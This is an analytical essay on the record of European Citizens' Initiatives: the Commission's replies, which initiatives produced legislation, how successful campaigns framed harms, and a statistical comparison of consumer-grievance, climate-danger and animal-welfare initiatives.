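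The Commission had set some new dates by the time the judges ruled. In a livestock strategy published on 7 July 2026, it committed to propose phasing out cages and ending the killing of male chicks. Proposals on chickens kept for eggs or meat are due before the end of 2026, and those on pigs should follow by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The Commission has given no dates for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, so the judgment matters most for them.

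Even hens could remain in cages until 2040 under a leaked draft that would give egg producers twelve years to change over, as FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reported. If that date survives, cages will end 21 years after the campaign finished collecting signatures. Olga Kikou, one of the organisers, objects that nearly two thirds of the industry is already cage-free. Parliament and the Council could still weaken the law or extend the transition.

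### The replies of 2026 on abortion and conversion practices

"My Voice, My Choice" called for an EU fund to help women who cannot get a safe abortion in their own country. Parliament supported it in a resolution in December 2025, and the prime ministers of Denmark, Estonia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden jointly urged the Commission to act. The Good Lobby describes this as the first time heads of government had publicly supported an initiative.

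The Commission replied to *My Voice, My Choice* on 26 February 2026. It said that the treaties limit the EU's powers over public health, but that countries can improve access to abortion with money from the European Social Fund Plus, which pays for employment and social programmes. They can do this within their own laws, including by moving money they have already received for other purposes. Because this help is available now, the Commission concluded that it did not need to propose a new legal instrument.

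Commentators disagree about how much the organisers won. *No additional funds* (Magenta, 2026) treats the reply as a rejection because it provides neither new law nor new money. The Good Lobby welcomes it as a modest but genuine step forward. Boyadjieva suggests that it may be closer to a win than the outcome of any earlier initiative. That is hard to reconcile with the directive and the regulation that followed Right2Water and "Ban Glyphosate". The value of the reply depends on whether governments volunteer to spend existing funds on abortion care, which in many cases would mean cutting something else. The five countries whose leaders backed the initiative are the obvious ones to watch.

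The organisers of the initiative on conversion practices asked for a binding legal ban on attempts to change or suppress people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Commission also opposed these practices. *Commission replies to the European Citizens Initiative to ban conversion practices* quotes von der Leyen as saying that they "have no place in our Union". But Agence Europe's *Ban on conversion therapies* reported that the Commission saw no legal basis for a binding act.

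The Commission therefore promised a non-binding recommendation in 2027 calling on national governments to introduce bans themselves. It will first consult national experts and wait for a study due in early 2027. Nine member states had comprehensive bans by August 2026, according to The Good Lobby, which leaves eighteen for the Commission to persuade.

Each of these two replies combines more than one of Brandt's patterns. The Commission cited limits on its powers in both, but did not give the simple refusal that her account would lead one to expect. On abortion, it offered something that governments could use immediately. On conversion practices, its reply fits all three patterns: the Commission shared the aim, thought it lacked the power and put off its response until the following year. The reply to the cohesion policy initiative fits her scheme better because it was a plain refusal.

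Her categories work better as separate questions about any demand: whether the Commission wants it, whether the Commission believes it has the power to propose it, and whether the Commission will still want it by the time a proposal is ready. Registration doesn't settle any of these questions. The Commission registered both initiatives, then objected that its powers were limited after the organisers had collected more than a million signatures.

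### Has any law followed?

The European Free Alliance (EFA), a party of regionalist movements, backed the cohesion policy initiative. After the Commission rejected it, EFA's *A heavy blow to direct democracy* claimed that the Commission had turned down all the citizens' proposals and that "not a single legislative act" had followed them in 13 years. The European Commission (2026) maintains that initiatives have produced "tangible outcomes", and cites better access to drinking water and the transparency rules for food safety studies.

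They reach such different results mainly because they count different things.

| What counts as a result | Initiatives that qualify | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislation that grants the main demand | None | 0 |
| EU legislation that grants part of the demand | Right2Water, Ban Glyphosate | 2 |
| Any binding EU act, including technical ones | The same two and Stop Finning | 3 |
| Any new step the Commission took or promised | The same three, Stop Vivisection, End the Cage Age, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics, Fur Free Europe and the ban on conversion practices | At least 8 |

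The Commission proposed the Drinking Water Directive as an explicit follow-up to Right2Water, so EFA's claim is wrong if taken literally and holds only under the strictest rule. The claim that the Commission turned everything down also leaves out its promise on cages.

The Commission has sometimes used the loosest rule. In March 2018 it said it had committed to follow up on three of the first four valid initiatives. Since it had taken no action on "One of Us", the three must include "Stop Vivisection", whose organisers had asked for the repeal of a directive but got only a conference and better enforcement.

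Counting promises can mislead scholars too. *The impact of direct democracy on policy change* presents "End the Cage Age" as its example of an initiative that changed EU policy directly, based on the Commission's 2021 announcement that it would propose a law. More than five years later, the Commission has not proposed it.

The second rule in the table is the most useful for a campaigner because it requires a law but does not require that the initiative got everything it asked for. Two of the fourteen initiatives meet it. The most recent replies have had little time to lead to legislation, so it is fairer to consider only the ten initiatives that the Commission answered by the end of 2023. Two of those, or 20%, have led to legislation. The Nature Restoration Regulation does not count because the Commission had already proposed it when it replied to "Save Bees and Farmers".

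These counts leave out changes in national law. *The impact of direct democracy on policy change* gives several examples. The Czech Republic banned cages for hens in 2020, while the Commission was still considering "End the Cage Age", and then pressed the Commission to act. Luxembourg banned glyphosate after the EU had renewed its approval. In France, by contrast, parliament twice rejected a phase-out of glyphosate, and a court annulled the bans that some mayors had introduced in their communes.

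It is hard to say how much the initiatives contributed to these changes. Czech campaigners had also organised a national citizens' initiative against caged hens, and glyphosate was already the subject of a fierce political dispute before signature collection began. The study's cases were chosen to illustrate how an initiative can have an effect, so they do not show how often it happens.

One of their cases, "People4Soil", asked for EU legislation to protect soil but failed to collect the required million signatures by its deadline in September 2017. Its organisers had taken their demands from a proposal that the Commission withdrew in 2014 after several governments opposed it. In 2021 Parliament cited the initiative in a resolution calling for soil protection, and the Commission consulted the public on a new soil strategy the same year. The support of about 500 institutions and organisations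 may have influenced Parliament more than the signatures did.

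## Which causes and framings drew a million people?

Five of the fifteen valid initiatives concern animal welfare, more than any other subject, and only one concerns consumer rights. The table sorts the initiatives by what their main demand would protect, whatever other reasons the organisers gave. For the fourteen that have had a reply, the sorting relies on the European Commission's published one-line summaries.

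| Subject | Initiatives | Number | Verified signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Stop Vivisection, End the Cage Age, Stop Finning, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics, Fur Free Europe | 5 | 6.4 million |
| The body and sexuality | One of Us, My Voice, My Choice, Ban on conversion practices | 3 | 4.0 million |
| Minorities and regions | Minority SafePack, Cohesion policy | 2 | 2.4 million |
| Environment and health | Ban Glyphosate, Save Bees and Farmers | 2 | 2.1 million |
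| Public services | Right2Water | 1 | 1.7 million |
| Consumer rights | Stop Destroying Videogames | 1 | 1.3 million |
| Foreign policy | Suspension of the EU–Israel agreement | 1 | 1.1 million |

The last column counts signatures rather than people, since one person can sign any number of initiatives.

Two of the animal welfare initiatives are hard to classify. Stop Finning concerns the survival of shark species as well as cruelty to individual sharks. Counting it as environmental would leave animal welfare with four initiatives, still the most of any subject. The organisers of Stop Vivisection objected to animal experiments partly on ethical grounds and partly because they considered them a poor guide to how humans will react. They counted people harmed by "erroneous science" among the victims, alongside millions of laboratory animals. But they wanted the EU to end animal experiments, so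 the initiative belongs with the other four.

How consumer rights are defined matters more for the claim about consumer grievances. The initiatives on cosmetics, water and glyphosate do not count as consumer grievances because none was about a loss to buyers, even though people buy cosmetics, pay water bills and eat food that may contain traces of glyphosate. If all three did count, eleven of the fifteen initiatives would still have nothing to do with consumers.

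No valid initiative had a catastrophic risk as its main subject either, though "Save Bees and Farmers" came close.

### What the successful texts have in common

Ten of the fifteen titles name something to stop, ban, save or get rid of, such as "End the Cage Age" and "Fur Free Europe". Most of the initiatives also have an easily identified victim, often someone other than the signer. In seven cases the victims could not have signed: five initiatives were about animals, one was about embryos, and one was mainly about people in Gaza, few of whom are EU citizens.

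This fits poorly with the claim in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that harms must be close to people as well as concrete. A caged hen or a bombed hospital is concrete but not close to most of the people who signed. The harms in these initiatives are mostly close in time, though, because they are already happening.

WeMove Europe's online signing page, *End the Cage Age*, began by saying that hundreds of millions of farm animals spend most of their lives in cages, and asked the Commission to end "this inhumane treatment". The organisers of "My Voice, My Choice", whose full text appears in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) My Voice* (2026), wrote that poor access to abortion puts women at risk of physical harm and leads to the loss of "countless lives and livelihoods", then added, "This must stop." The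 European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Ban on Conversion Practices in the European Union* describes a campaign with one demand, a binding legal ban on practices that people are carrying out now.

Right2Water is the clearest exception. Its organisers were largely trying to prevent future privatisation, although some people already lacked access to water.

Having a single demand helps less consistently. Ten of the fifteen initiatives had one main demand that fits in a short sentence. The other five were Right2Water, "Ban Glyphosate", Minority SafePack, "Save Bees and Farmers" and "Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics". Minority SafePack had nine proposals and still gathered over 1.1 million verified signatures. Many of its supporters may have signed because they belonged to a national minority, without studying the proposals.

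The texts differ most on who is to blame. Only the EU–Israel initiative names a wrongdoer in its title. The official text of "My Voice, My Choice" criticises the treatment of reproductive care "as a luxury" but accuses no particular government, church or party. The organisers may have deliberately avoided doing so because they were asking governments to join a voluntary scheme. Campaigners were often blunter on their own websites than in the official text.

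*Constructing policy narratives for transnational mobilization* (Tosun and Schaub, 2021) examines the stories told in 59 initiatives registered between 2012 and 2020. It uses the Narrative Policy Framework, which analyses political arguments as stories with victims, villains who harm them and heroes who can help. Tosun and Schaub looked at whether organisers mentioned each of these characters, described costs and benefits, and cited evidence.

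They found that organisers mostly used the "devil shift", a story that dwells on the villains and their power more than on the heroes who could put things right. Organisers also used evidence and talk of costs and benefits to draw in people who had not previously taken a side.

This describes how organisers try to persuade people, not what works. Only nine of the initiatives registered in those years ever became valid, so at least 50 of the 59 failed. If stories about villains predominated in a sample of mostly failed initiatives, a villain cannot be enough to make an initiative succeed.

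The other shared features are not enough for success either. An initiative called "Stop starvation for 8% of the European population!" had identifiable victims and a wrong already happening, but it collected only 314 signatures, according to citizens-initiative.eu. Another, against torture and inhuman treatment at Europe's borders, collected 25,124. Few people may have heard of either one. A concrete present wrong seems nearly necessary for success, but many campaigns have had one and failed.

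### Pesticides as one chemical

The harm that pesticides do is hard to picture because there are many products, most people never handle the ones used on farms, and any damage to health or wildlife builds up slowly. The organisers of "Ban Glyphosate" made it concrete by focusing on one widely used weedkiller.

The organisations campaigning against glyphosate first had to agree on what to say about it. According to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Stop Glyphosate* (2021), some cared most about the link with cancer, others about biodiversity and others about corporate power. A coordinator wrote a draft, and the partners revised it several times until it covered all their concerns.

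WeMove Europe's *Ban glyphosate and protect people and the environment from toxic pesticides*, the campaign page of the group that coordinated the initiative, gave these concerns very different amounts of space. It opened by asking readers whether they knew that a poisonous chemical that might cause cancer "could be present in your body". The argument then ran as follows:

1. Farmers spray glyphosate on our food.
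2. Scientists have found traces of it in the urine of nearly half the people they tested.
3. The World Health Organization has called it "probably carcinogenic".
4. Monsanto, which makes it, is lobbying to protect its profits and paying for studies that present it as safe.

The page mentioned damage to plants and animals only briefly, in one sentence near the top and again further down. It therefore presented a general worry about farming as a possible threat to the reader's own body, and named a company as responsible. Greenpeace published a launch statement in which the head of a health organisation also placed the danger near readers, describing thousands of tonnes of glyphosate being sprayed on "our fields, in our countryside and our neighbourhoods".

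The case on the campaign page was weaker than it sounded, because traces of a chemical in urine show that people were exposed to it but not that the amount was harmful. The EU's own agencies also rejected classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Still, the example shows that a harm can feel concrete even when experts dispute whether it exists.

The organisers' demands went beyond glyphosate. They wanted public authorities, instead of the pesticide industry, to commission the safety studies, and they wanted binding targets to reduce all pesticides, leading to "a pesticide-free future". So a campaign can lead with one vivid example and ask for something much broader.

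People also had a reason to sign the glyphosate initiative quickly. In 2016 the Commission extended the chemical's licence by only 18 months, so another decision was due in 2017. The organisers stopped collecting signatures that July, about five months after registration, to submit the initiative before the decision.

### Ecological decline as bees

Some of the same organisers returned in 2019 with "Save Bees and Farmers". They had a recent success to imitate in the German state of Bavaria. Earlier that year, 1.7 million people there, or 18% of those eligible, had signed a state-level initiative to protect bees and biodiversity, according to EU Reporter's *Save #Bees and #Farmers, says alliance of 90 civil society organizations* (2019). The European initiative would collect fewer signatures than that from the whole EU.

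The campaign was about the decline of nature under intensive farming, which is harder to picture than a single chemical. WeMove Europe's *Save Bees and Farmers* made it concrete with its first sentence, "Bees are dying out." It blamed "big pesticide producers like Bayer-Monsanto" and presented farmers as victims, forced to use pesticides to survive. This was useful because a campaign to change farming could easily have sounded like an attack on farmers.

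The organisers then explained on the page why people who don't care much about insects should sign. They wrote that bees pollinate a third of the food we eat, and that without them "there would literally be no food!" The second claim does not follow, since losing a third of our food would still leave two thirds. It is also probably the plainest warning of catastrophe in any of the successful campaigns, and the initiative still reached a million signatures. But the organisers led with the bees, which people can see disappearing, and used the catastrophe to explain why their disappearance mattered.

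Their demand was bigger than the one about glyphosate. They argued that "we can't just keep banning individual types of pesticides". Besides the complete phase-out, they asked the EU to restore natural ecosystems on farmland and support small farms. They admitted to readers that this was "a big ask".

The two campaigns are worth comparing because they shared organisers, aimed for farming without synthetic pesticides, and raised similar amounts of money.

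| | Ban Glyphosate | Save Bees and Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Main image | One chemical in the reader's body | Bees dying out |
| Main demand | Ban one weedkiller | Phase out all synthetic pesticides |
| Time collecting | About 5 months | 2 years |
| Signatures collected | 1.32 million | 1.18 million |
| Average per day | About 8,400 | About 1,600 |

"Ban Glyphosate" collected signatures about five times as fast as the bee campaign. This is consistent with people responding more readily to a threat to their own bodies than to one that reaches them through nature. But the bee campaign ran during the pandemic, which ruined its plan to collect signatures in the street. The glyphosate organisers also had an upcoming decision to campaign around and, the Forum reports, a large audience ready to sign from the first day.

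The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Save Bees and Farmers!* (2023) reports that the pandemic also caused "concrete fears" that pushed concern about biodiversity and climate into the background. This supports the view that immediate dangers crowd out more distant ones. But it is only an explanation offered after a difficult campaign, and the closed streets alone might account for the slow signature collection.

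### Stop TTIP

Stop TTIP, the largest campaign associated with the instrument, is not among the fifteen. It opposed the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States, and CETA, a similar agreement with Canada. After the Commission refused to register the initiative in 2014, the organisers collected signatures unofficially and had about 3.26 million by 2015, nearly twice as many as any valid initiative. By the time the General Court overturned the refusal in 2017 (case T-754/14), they no longer intended to collect signatures, so the initiative's official total is zero.

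The unofficial total is not fully comparable with the others because national authorities never checked it. According to citizens-initiative.eu, the organisers tried to follow the formal rules, but Greenwood (2019) writes in *The European Citizens' Initiative* that they did without the instrument's "clunky procedures", so signing may have been easier. Still, if authorities had rejected a fifth of the signatures, a larger share than they are known to have rejected for any valid initiative, 2.6 million would have remained.

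A trade agreement is about as abstract as a political subject can be, and this one was still being negotiated, so it had not yet harmed anybody. *Framing TTIP in the wake of the Greenpeace leaks*, a study of how the campaign's arguments spread into the news, shows how the organisers dealt with this. *Framing TTIP in the wake of the Greenpeace leaks* analysed 21 posts from the campaign's Facebook page in April 2016. Everything the posts predicted about the agreement's effects was a threat:

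- **Food and safety standards.** Europe would lower or bypass its rules to satisfy American demands, which could let genetically modified vegetables and meat into European shops.
- **Private courts.** Foreign companies could sue governments before special tribunals outside the ordinary courts, and the fear of being sued would discourage governments from passing strict laws.
- **Corporate power.** The agreement would put the interests of corporations above those of citizens and so weaken democracy.

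The posts also criticized officials for negotiating the agreement in secret and giving parliaments and citizens little say. The Commission's refusal to register the initiative may have reinforced this complaint. Greenwood notes that some rejected campaigns promoted themselves as "the initiative they didn't want you to sign".

These posts date from after the signature collection, but the study notes that the campaign had used the same arguments long before. The study also examined 68 articles that twelve news sites in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom published over three days in May 2016, just after Greenpeace leaked documents from the negotiations. The threat to European standards appeared in every French and British article and in two thirds of the German and Spanish ones. Jobs and growth, the Commission's main argument for the agreement, appeared in fewer than a third.

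The leak gave journalists a reason to write about standards and secrecy, so the campaign was not solely responsible for this coverage. Concerns also varied by country, with private courts prominent in the German debate and almost absent from the other three. Because the treaty covered so many subjects, campaigners had several concrete fears to choose from, and different ones could catch on in different places.

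Stop TTIP is evidence for both sides of the argument about consumers. Fear of worse food, a consumer concern, was central to the campaign. But people feared losing protections they already had. Nobody had yet lost anything they had bought, so this was not a consumer grievance like the videogames initiative.

Stop TTIP is also the best evidence in the record that millions of Europeans will sign against a future danger. That matters for AI risk, which also lies mostly in the future. But the campaigners could point to a particular agreement, the officials negotiating it and foods that might soon appear in shops. The danger they described was serious but far short of a catastrophe.

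### The EU–Israel initiative

The organisers of the initiative to suspend the EU's agreement with Israel reported 1.3 million signatures in six months, from 13 January to 15 July 2026. This shows how quickly people will sign for a cause that doesn't benefit them as consumers. Suspending a trade agreement might even make some goods more expensive for them.

The text of the initiative to suspend the EU's association agreement with Israel has all the features common among the successful initiatives. *One million Europeans ask the EU to suspend association agreement with Israel* (Genovese, 2026) quotes the passage that holds Israel responsible for "an unprecedented level of killing and injury of civilians" and for the systematic destruction of hospitals in Gaza. The victims are civilians, the wrongdoer is a state, the harm has already happened, and the demand is to suspend one agreement. Because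 the EU is a party to that agreement, Europeans who felt powerless to affect the war could at least ask their own institutions to stop cooperating with one side. "One of Us" made a similar appeal by asking the EU to stop funding work that destroys embryos.

The count rose unevenly:

| Period in 2026 | Signatures added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 31 March | Nearly 600,000 | About 7,800 |
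| 31 March to 13 April | About 400,000 | About 31,000 |
| 13 April to 15 July | About 300,000 | About 3,200 |

The figure for 31 March comes from Pavese (2026). The Left group in the European Parliament announced the millionth signature on the evening of 13 April. Agence Europe's *ECI calling for suspension of EU-Israel Association Agreement has reached one million* (2026) reported that about 380,000 of the signatures came from France. Torbidoni (2026) reported the organisers' claim that no initiative had reached a million faster. The Israel initiative was faster than "Ban Glyphosate", which took about five months.

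The initiative had passed the national threshold in ten countries by mid-April and in eleven a week later, according to the European Left Alliance's *One million people have spoken* (2026). The Alliance, a political party, launched the initiative with civil society groups and pro-Palestinian movements.

The daily rate of signatures roughly quadrupled at the start of April and then fell to a tenth of its peak. The official text stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain those changes. Events in the war, publicity as the total neared a million and a final push by the organisers could explain them. The organisers may also have added paper signatures to the count in batches, which would make the surge look sharper than it was.

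## Have consumer grievances done better than warnings of catastrophe?

Consumer grievances have not clearly done better than warnings of catastrophe. Of the eleven consumer initiatives that collected signatures to the end, one became valid. None of the ten initiatives about climate change and other large-scale dangers did, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Animal welfare initiatives did far better than either group, and five of the seven became valid.

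### Sorting the closed initiatives

The successful initiatives alone can't settle the question, because a theme that is common among them may be just as common among failures. *What catches the attention of Europe?* (2025) has this limitation, since it examined the subjects of the first twelve successes to find themes that can mobilise people across the EU.

The comparison here therefore starts from the 100 closed initiatives on the list at citizens-initiative.eu. It leaves out initiatives that organisers withdrew or that are still open. The rule for each group looks at the main demand, not at how many people signed:

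- **Consumer grievances** ask for something that buyers or users of a product or service have lost or lack, including information about it.
- **Large-scale dangers** concern climate change, a pandemic or damage to the environment as a whole.
- **Animal welfare** initiatives seek to end or reduce harm to animals.

The third of the three groups consists of the five valid animal initiatives, along with "End the Slaughter Age" and "Stop Cruelty Stop Slaughter".

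| Consumer grievance | Signatures | Large-scale danger | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Destroying Videogames | 1,448,270 | Ban Fossil Fuel Advertising | 279,280 |
| Eat ORIGINal (food labels) | 992,908 | Right to Cure (pandemic medicines) | 254,027 |
| Stop Fake Food (food labels) | 799,301 | End Ecocide | 119,317 |
| European Free Vaping Initiative | 121,012 | Actions on Climate Emergency | 90,764 |
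| Vegan Meal | 8,003 | Ending the aviation fuel tax exemption | 75,301 |
| European EcoScore (environmental labels) | 7,433 | A price for carbon | 61,047 |
| Save your right, save your flight | 6,548 | The fast, fair and effective solution to climate change | 24,249 |
| EU Live Bus Stop Info | 3,745 | European Environment Authority | 14,753 |
| Smarter vaping regulation | – | Air-Quotas | 7,278 |
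| Vegetarian and vegan food labels | – | Environmental protection in all policies | 2,498 |
| Single Communication Tariff Act (phone charges) | – | | |

The campaigners' list has no signature total for "Eat ORIGINal", so the figure in the table comes from the counter on a campaign page. Three other consumer initiatives have no known signature count, but none of them became valid.

Some of the sorting is debatable. "Vegan Meal" could count as animal welfare. Cannabis legalisation could count as a consumer cause if vaping does, but the table leaves it out because it is mainly a matter of criminal law. Initiatives on a single part of the environment, such as soil or plastic waste, do not count as large-scale dangers. The most important of these is "Save Bees and Farmers", because it succeeded.

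| Group | Closed | Valid | Success rate | Median signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer grievances | 11 | 1 | 9% | About 64,500 |
| Large-scale dangers | 10 | 0 | 0% | About 68,200 |
| Animal welfare | 7 | 5 | 71% | About 1.3 million |

The medians use reported signatures where available and verified ones otherwise. The typical consumer initiative and the typical danger initiative did about equally badly. Pairing every consumer initiative that has a count with every danger initiative gives 80 pairs, and the consumer initiative has more signatures in 44 of them (55%), barely more than half.

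The consumer median also depends heavily on which initiatives are counted, because most ended either near a million signatures or below 10,000. Without "Vegan Meal" the median would rise to 121,012, and without "Eat ORIGINal" it would fall to 8,003.

The two groups differ much more when only their most successful initiatives are compared. Three consumer initiatives collected about 800,000 signatures or more, while the best danger initiative did not reach 280,000. All ten danger initiatives together collected 928,514, fewer than "Eat ORIGINal" alone. This is the best evidence in the record for the claim about consumers. Most consumer grievances attract little support, but the few that catch on collect far more signatures than any warning about the climate has.

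### Could the difference be chance?

Most initiatives fail whatever they are about, so ten failures out of ten could be bad luck. If every initiative had a 12% chance of success, close to the overall rate that Alemanno calculated in 2025, the probability that ten would all fail would be 28% (0.88^10). With the 15% success rate of closed initiatives, it would be 20%. At a 12% chance each, it would take 24 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

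Ten failures do not rule out fairly good odds, because ten initiatives that each had a one-in-four chance of success would all fail about 6% of the time.

One of the 11 consumer initiatives succeeded, and none of the 10 danger initiatives did. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable to the consumer group. If the one success had fallen on any of the 21 initiatives at random, it would have landed in the consumer group 52% of the time (11 in 21). The result is therefore no evidence that consumer grievances succeed more often.

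With so few cases, a real difference between the two kinds of appeal would be hard to detect, so the result isn't evidence that they work equally well either. Because no initiative in the danger group succeeded, five of the eleven consumer initiatives would have had to succeed to make chance an unlikely explanation. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The consumer initiatives' lead among the most-signed initiatives is slightly stronger evidence, but still weak. Three of the 21 initiatives passed 300,000 signatures, and all three were about consumer grievances. If the three initiatives without a count did not pass 300,000, this would happen by chance about 12% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 300,000 threshold was chosen after the results were known.

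The difference in success rates also disappears if "Save Bees and Farmers", which warned of a world without food, is counted among the initiatives about large-scale dangers. Each group then has one success in eleven.

The advantage of animal welfare is much harder to explain by chance. If successes had fallen at random, animal welfare would have beaten the danger group this clearly about 0.3% of the time and the consumer group about 1.3%. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because animal welfare stood out only after the results were known and because the same supporters could sign several animal initiatives. The gap is still large, and if the two animal initiatives that organisers withdrew are counted as failures, five of nine succeeded.

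The record suggests that some concrete, present harms mobilise people better than large-scale dangers do, but it doesn't support focusing on harms to consumers in particular.

### The consumer initiatives that failed

"Eat ORIGINal! Unmask your food" was an initiative to require country-of-origin labels on every food product in the EU. In *Tell us where our food comes from*, WeMove Europe asked readers to imagine buying eggs they thought were local, then finding out they came from the other side of the world. It called this "food fraud" and blamed "food giants" for using a legal loophole. It described harm to local farmers and the environment as well as to shoppers.

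The counter on that page stood at 992,908. Il Piccolo's *#Stopciboanonimo* (2019) reports that the Italian farmers' union Coldiretti, which promoted the initiative with organisations from other countries, claimed in October 2019 to have 1.1 million signatures. If that is right, this is a third initiative that passed a million reported signatures without becoming valid. The usual verification losses of 7% to 14% could explain why, since they would reduce 1.1 million signatures to between 946,000 and 1.02 million.

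Support was also very uneven. Coldiretti reported about 20,000 signatures from a single Italian province. In Hungary, where the initiative needed more than 15,000 signatures to reach the national threshold, the election committee certified 62, according to Daily News Hungary's *Election committee green-lights European citizens initiative on food quality assurance*.

"Stop Fake Food" took up the same cause five years later. It had collected just over 260,000 signatures by April 2025 and added about 540,000 more before it closed that September. The European Economic and Social Committee's *ECI Day 2025 ECI Stop Fake Food* (2025) sets out its four demands:

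1. Change the customs rule under which the last place of processing can decide where a food officially comes from.
2. Ban imports of food made with substances or methods that the EU forbids.
3. Increase border checks to stop food scams.
4. Extend country-of-origin labels to all food.

Only the last demand is mainly about informing shoppers. The others would also protect European farmers from foreign competition. Farmers may have signed to protect their income, so these two initiatives are not purely consumer grievances. Without them, the videogames initiative is the only consumer initiative that collected more than 121,012 signatures.

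Vaping raises a similar problem, because two initiatives failed even though people who vape had an obvious personal stake in the rules. The first ended in 2014 with 121,012 signatures. Vaping companies and their trade bodies ran the second, "Let's demand smarter vaping regulation!", and its organisers included the Czech Vaping Association and the people behind an Italian trade fair. Tobacco Reporter's *Petitioners Call for Common-Sense Regulation* described it as much better planned than its predecessors. By the time of that article, it had raised €35,000, including €10,000 from the tobacco company Imperial Brands.

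The smallest consumer initiatives are the clearest evidence that a concrete grievance is not enough to attract signatures. "Save your right, save your flight" concerned air passengers, a very large group, many of whom have had a flight delayed or cancelled, but it collected 6,548 signatures. An initiative for live information at bus stops collected 3,745. Both problems are easy to picture and already affect the people asked to sign. But few people may have heard of either initiative, and a late bus may not make people angry enough to look up their identity number in order to sign.

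### What the climate initiatives asked for

Most initiatives in the danger group did not rely on warnings of catastrophe, so the group is a less direct test of such warnings than its name suggests. These initiatives dealt with catastrophic subjects, but several presented them as problems of tax or administration.

"Actions on Climate Emergency" is the clearest exception. It came from Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement. On the campaign page, Fridays for Future's *Our objectives*, the organisers described climate change as a serious threat to ecosystems, human life and society. They illustrated it with Greenland's melting ice, which they suggested people might one day recognise as a tipping point in the "climate catastrophe". They wanted the EU to:

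- cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2035;
- put a carbon charge on imports;
- refuse free trade treaties with countries whose policies would not keep warming to 1.5°C;
- produce free teaching materials about climate change.

The initiative collected 90,764 signatures. A lack of public concern cannot explain why it failed. Ilia notes that in March and April 2021, while the initiative was still open, climate change ranked first among the world's most serious problems for the first time in an EU-wide survey. She also notes that few people know the European Citizens' Initiative exists.

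The result fits the idea that warnings of catastrophe leave people worried but inactive, but a weak campaign could also explain it. On the campaign's page, the organisers told supporters to inform their parents and friends, and said they were still setting up a network with the national Fridays groups.

Four of the six climate initiatives asked mainly for a price, tax or ration on emissions:

- **A price for carbon** wanted a minimum price for carbon dioxide, an end to free pollution permits and a charge on imports. According to the European Commission's *New initiative registered*, the money would pay for energy saving, renewable energy and lower taxes on people with low incomes.
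- **The fast, fair and effective solution to climate change** proposed a "carbon fee and dividend", in which the state charges for fossil fuels and pays the revenue back to the public. Members of Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that promotes this policy, ran it, as Collis, in *CCL Europe builds support for fee and dividend with EU petition*, explains.
- **Ending the aviation fuel tax exemption** wanted airlines to pay tax on their fuel.
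- **Air-Quotas** would give each citizen a yearly carbon allowance covering everything they consume, starting with flights, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Putting citizens in charge* (2025).

The best of these four collected 75,301 signatures, fewer than either of the two other climate initiatives, on fossil fuel advertising and the climate emergency. Even an initiative that named the planet in its title put pricing first. "Save the Planet by shifting taxation from labour to greenhouse gas emissions", which organisers withdrew in 2024, aimed for climate neutrality five years earlier than planned. It would have removed the cap on the carbon price to achieve this, as Agence Europe's *European Commission registers European citizens' initiative on reducing greenhouse gases* (2024) reported.

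These initiatives may therefore have failed because of what they demanded rather than the danger they warned about. A carbon price is hard to explain in a sentence, and most people can see that it might make their heating or holidays more expensive. The successful animal initiatives left the visible costs to farmers, fur producers and cosmetics companies, and the videogames initiative left them to publishers. It is harder to get people to sign for a charge they would pay themselves, however serious the danger it addresses.

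The climate initiatives also had bad timing. Four of the six collected signatures through the pandemic and closed between May and September 2021. "End the Cage Age" had closed in September 2019, before the pandemic began.

### Four differences in one claim

Consumer grievances and warnings of catastrophe differ in several ways. A consumer grievance is usually about a concrete harm that the person signing already suffers, and its demand is narrow. Warnings of catastrophe are usually more abstract, describe a future harm to everybody and ask for broad action. Even if consumer grievances did do better, a campaigner would not know which of these properties to copy.

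A few initiatives help to separate them, because they combine the properties differently.

| Initiative | Signatures | Harm | Timing | Who is harmed | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop TTIP (unofficial count) | 3.26 million | Partly concrete | Future | The signer and others | Narrow |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | 1.45 million | Concrete | Present | The signer | Narrow |
| End the Cage Age | 1.40 million | Concrete | Present | Others | Narrow |
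| Stop Cruelty Stop Slaughter | 1.22 million | Concrete | Present | Others | Broad |
| Ban Fossil Fuel Advertising | 279,280 | Abstract | Present and future | Everyone | Narrow |
| Actions on Climate Emergency | 90,764 | Abstract | Mostly future | Everyone | Broad |
| Save your right, save your flight | 6,548 | Concrete | Present | The signer | Narrow |

People do not seem to sign out of self-interest. The initiatives on cages and videogames are alike in every column except who is harmed, and they collected almost the same number of signatures. Overall, animal welfare initiatives succeeded far more often than consumer grievances, although their signers had nothing to gain. People may find it easier to recruit friends to a moral cause than to a complaint about their own purchases. The difference may also come from the strength of animal-protection organisations, so it would be rash to conclude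 that self-interest puts people off.

Whether a harm is present or future does not by itself determine how much support an initiative attracts. "Right to Cure" sought wider access to vaccines and treatments during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the disease was killing people across Europe. It collected 254,027 signatures, about a quarter of what it needed. Opponents of TTIP attracted many times more support against an agreement that had not yet come into force. But nearly all the valid initiatives concerned harms already under way, so it is probably harder to mobilize people against a future danger.

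A narrow demand may help, but the evidence is inconsistent. The initiative on fossil fuel advertising proposed one easily understood ban and collected three times as many signatures as "Actions on Climate Emergency", which made four demands. The aviation fuel initiative also made a narrow demand, but it collected fewer signatures than "End Ecocide", which proposed making the mass destruction of ecosystems a crime. "Stop Cruelty Stop Slaughter" passed a million reported signatures with a very broad demand.

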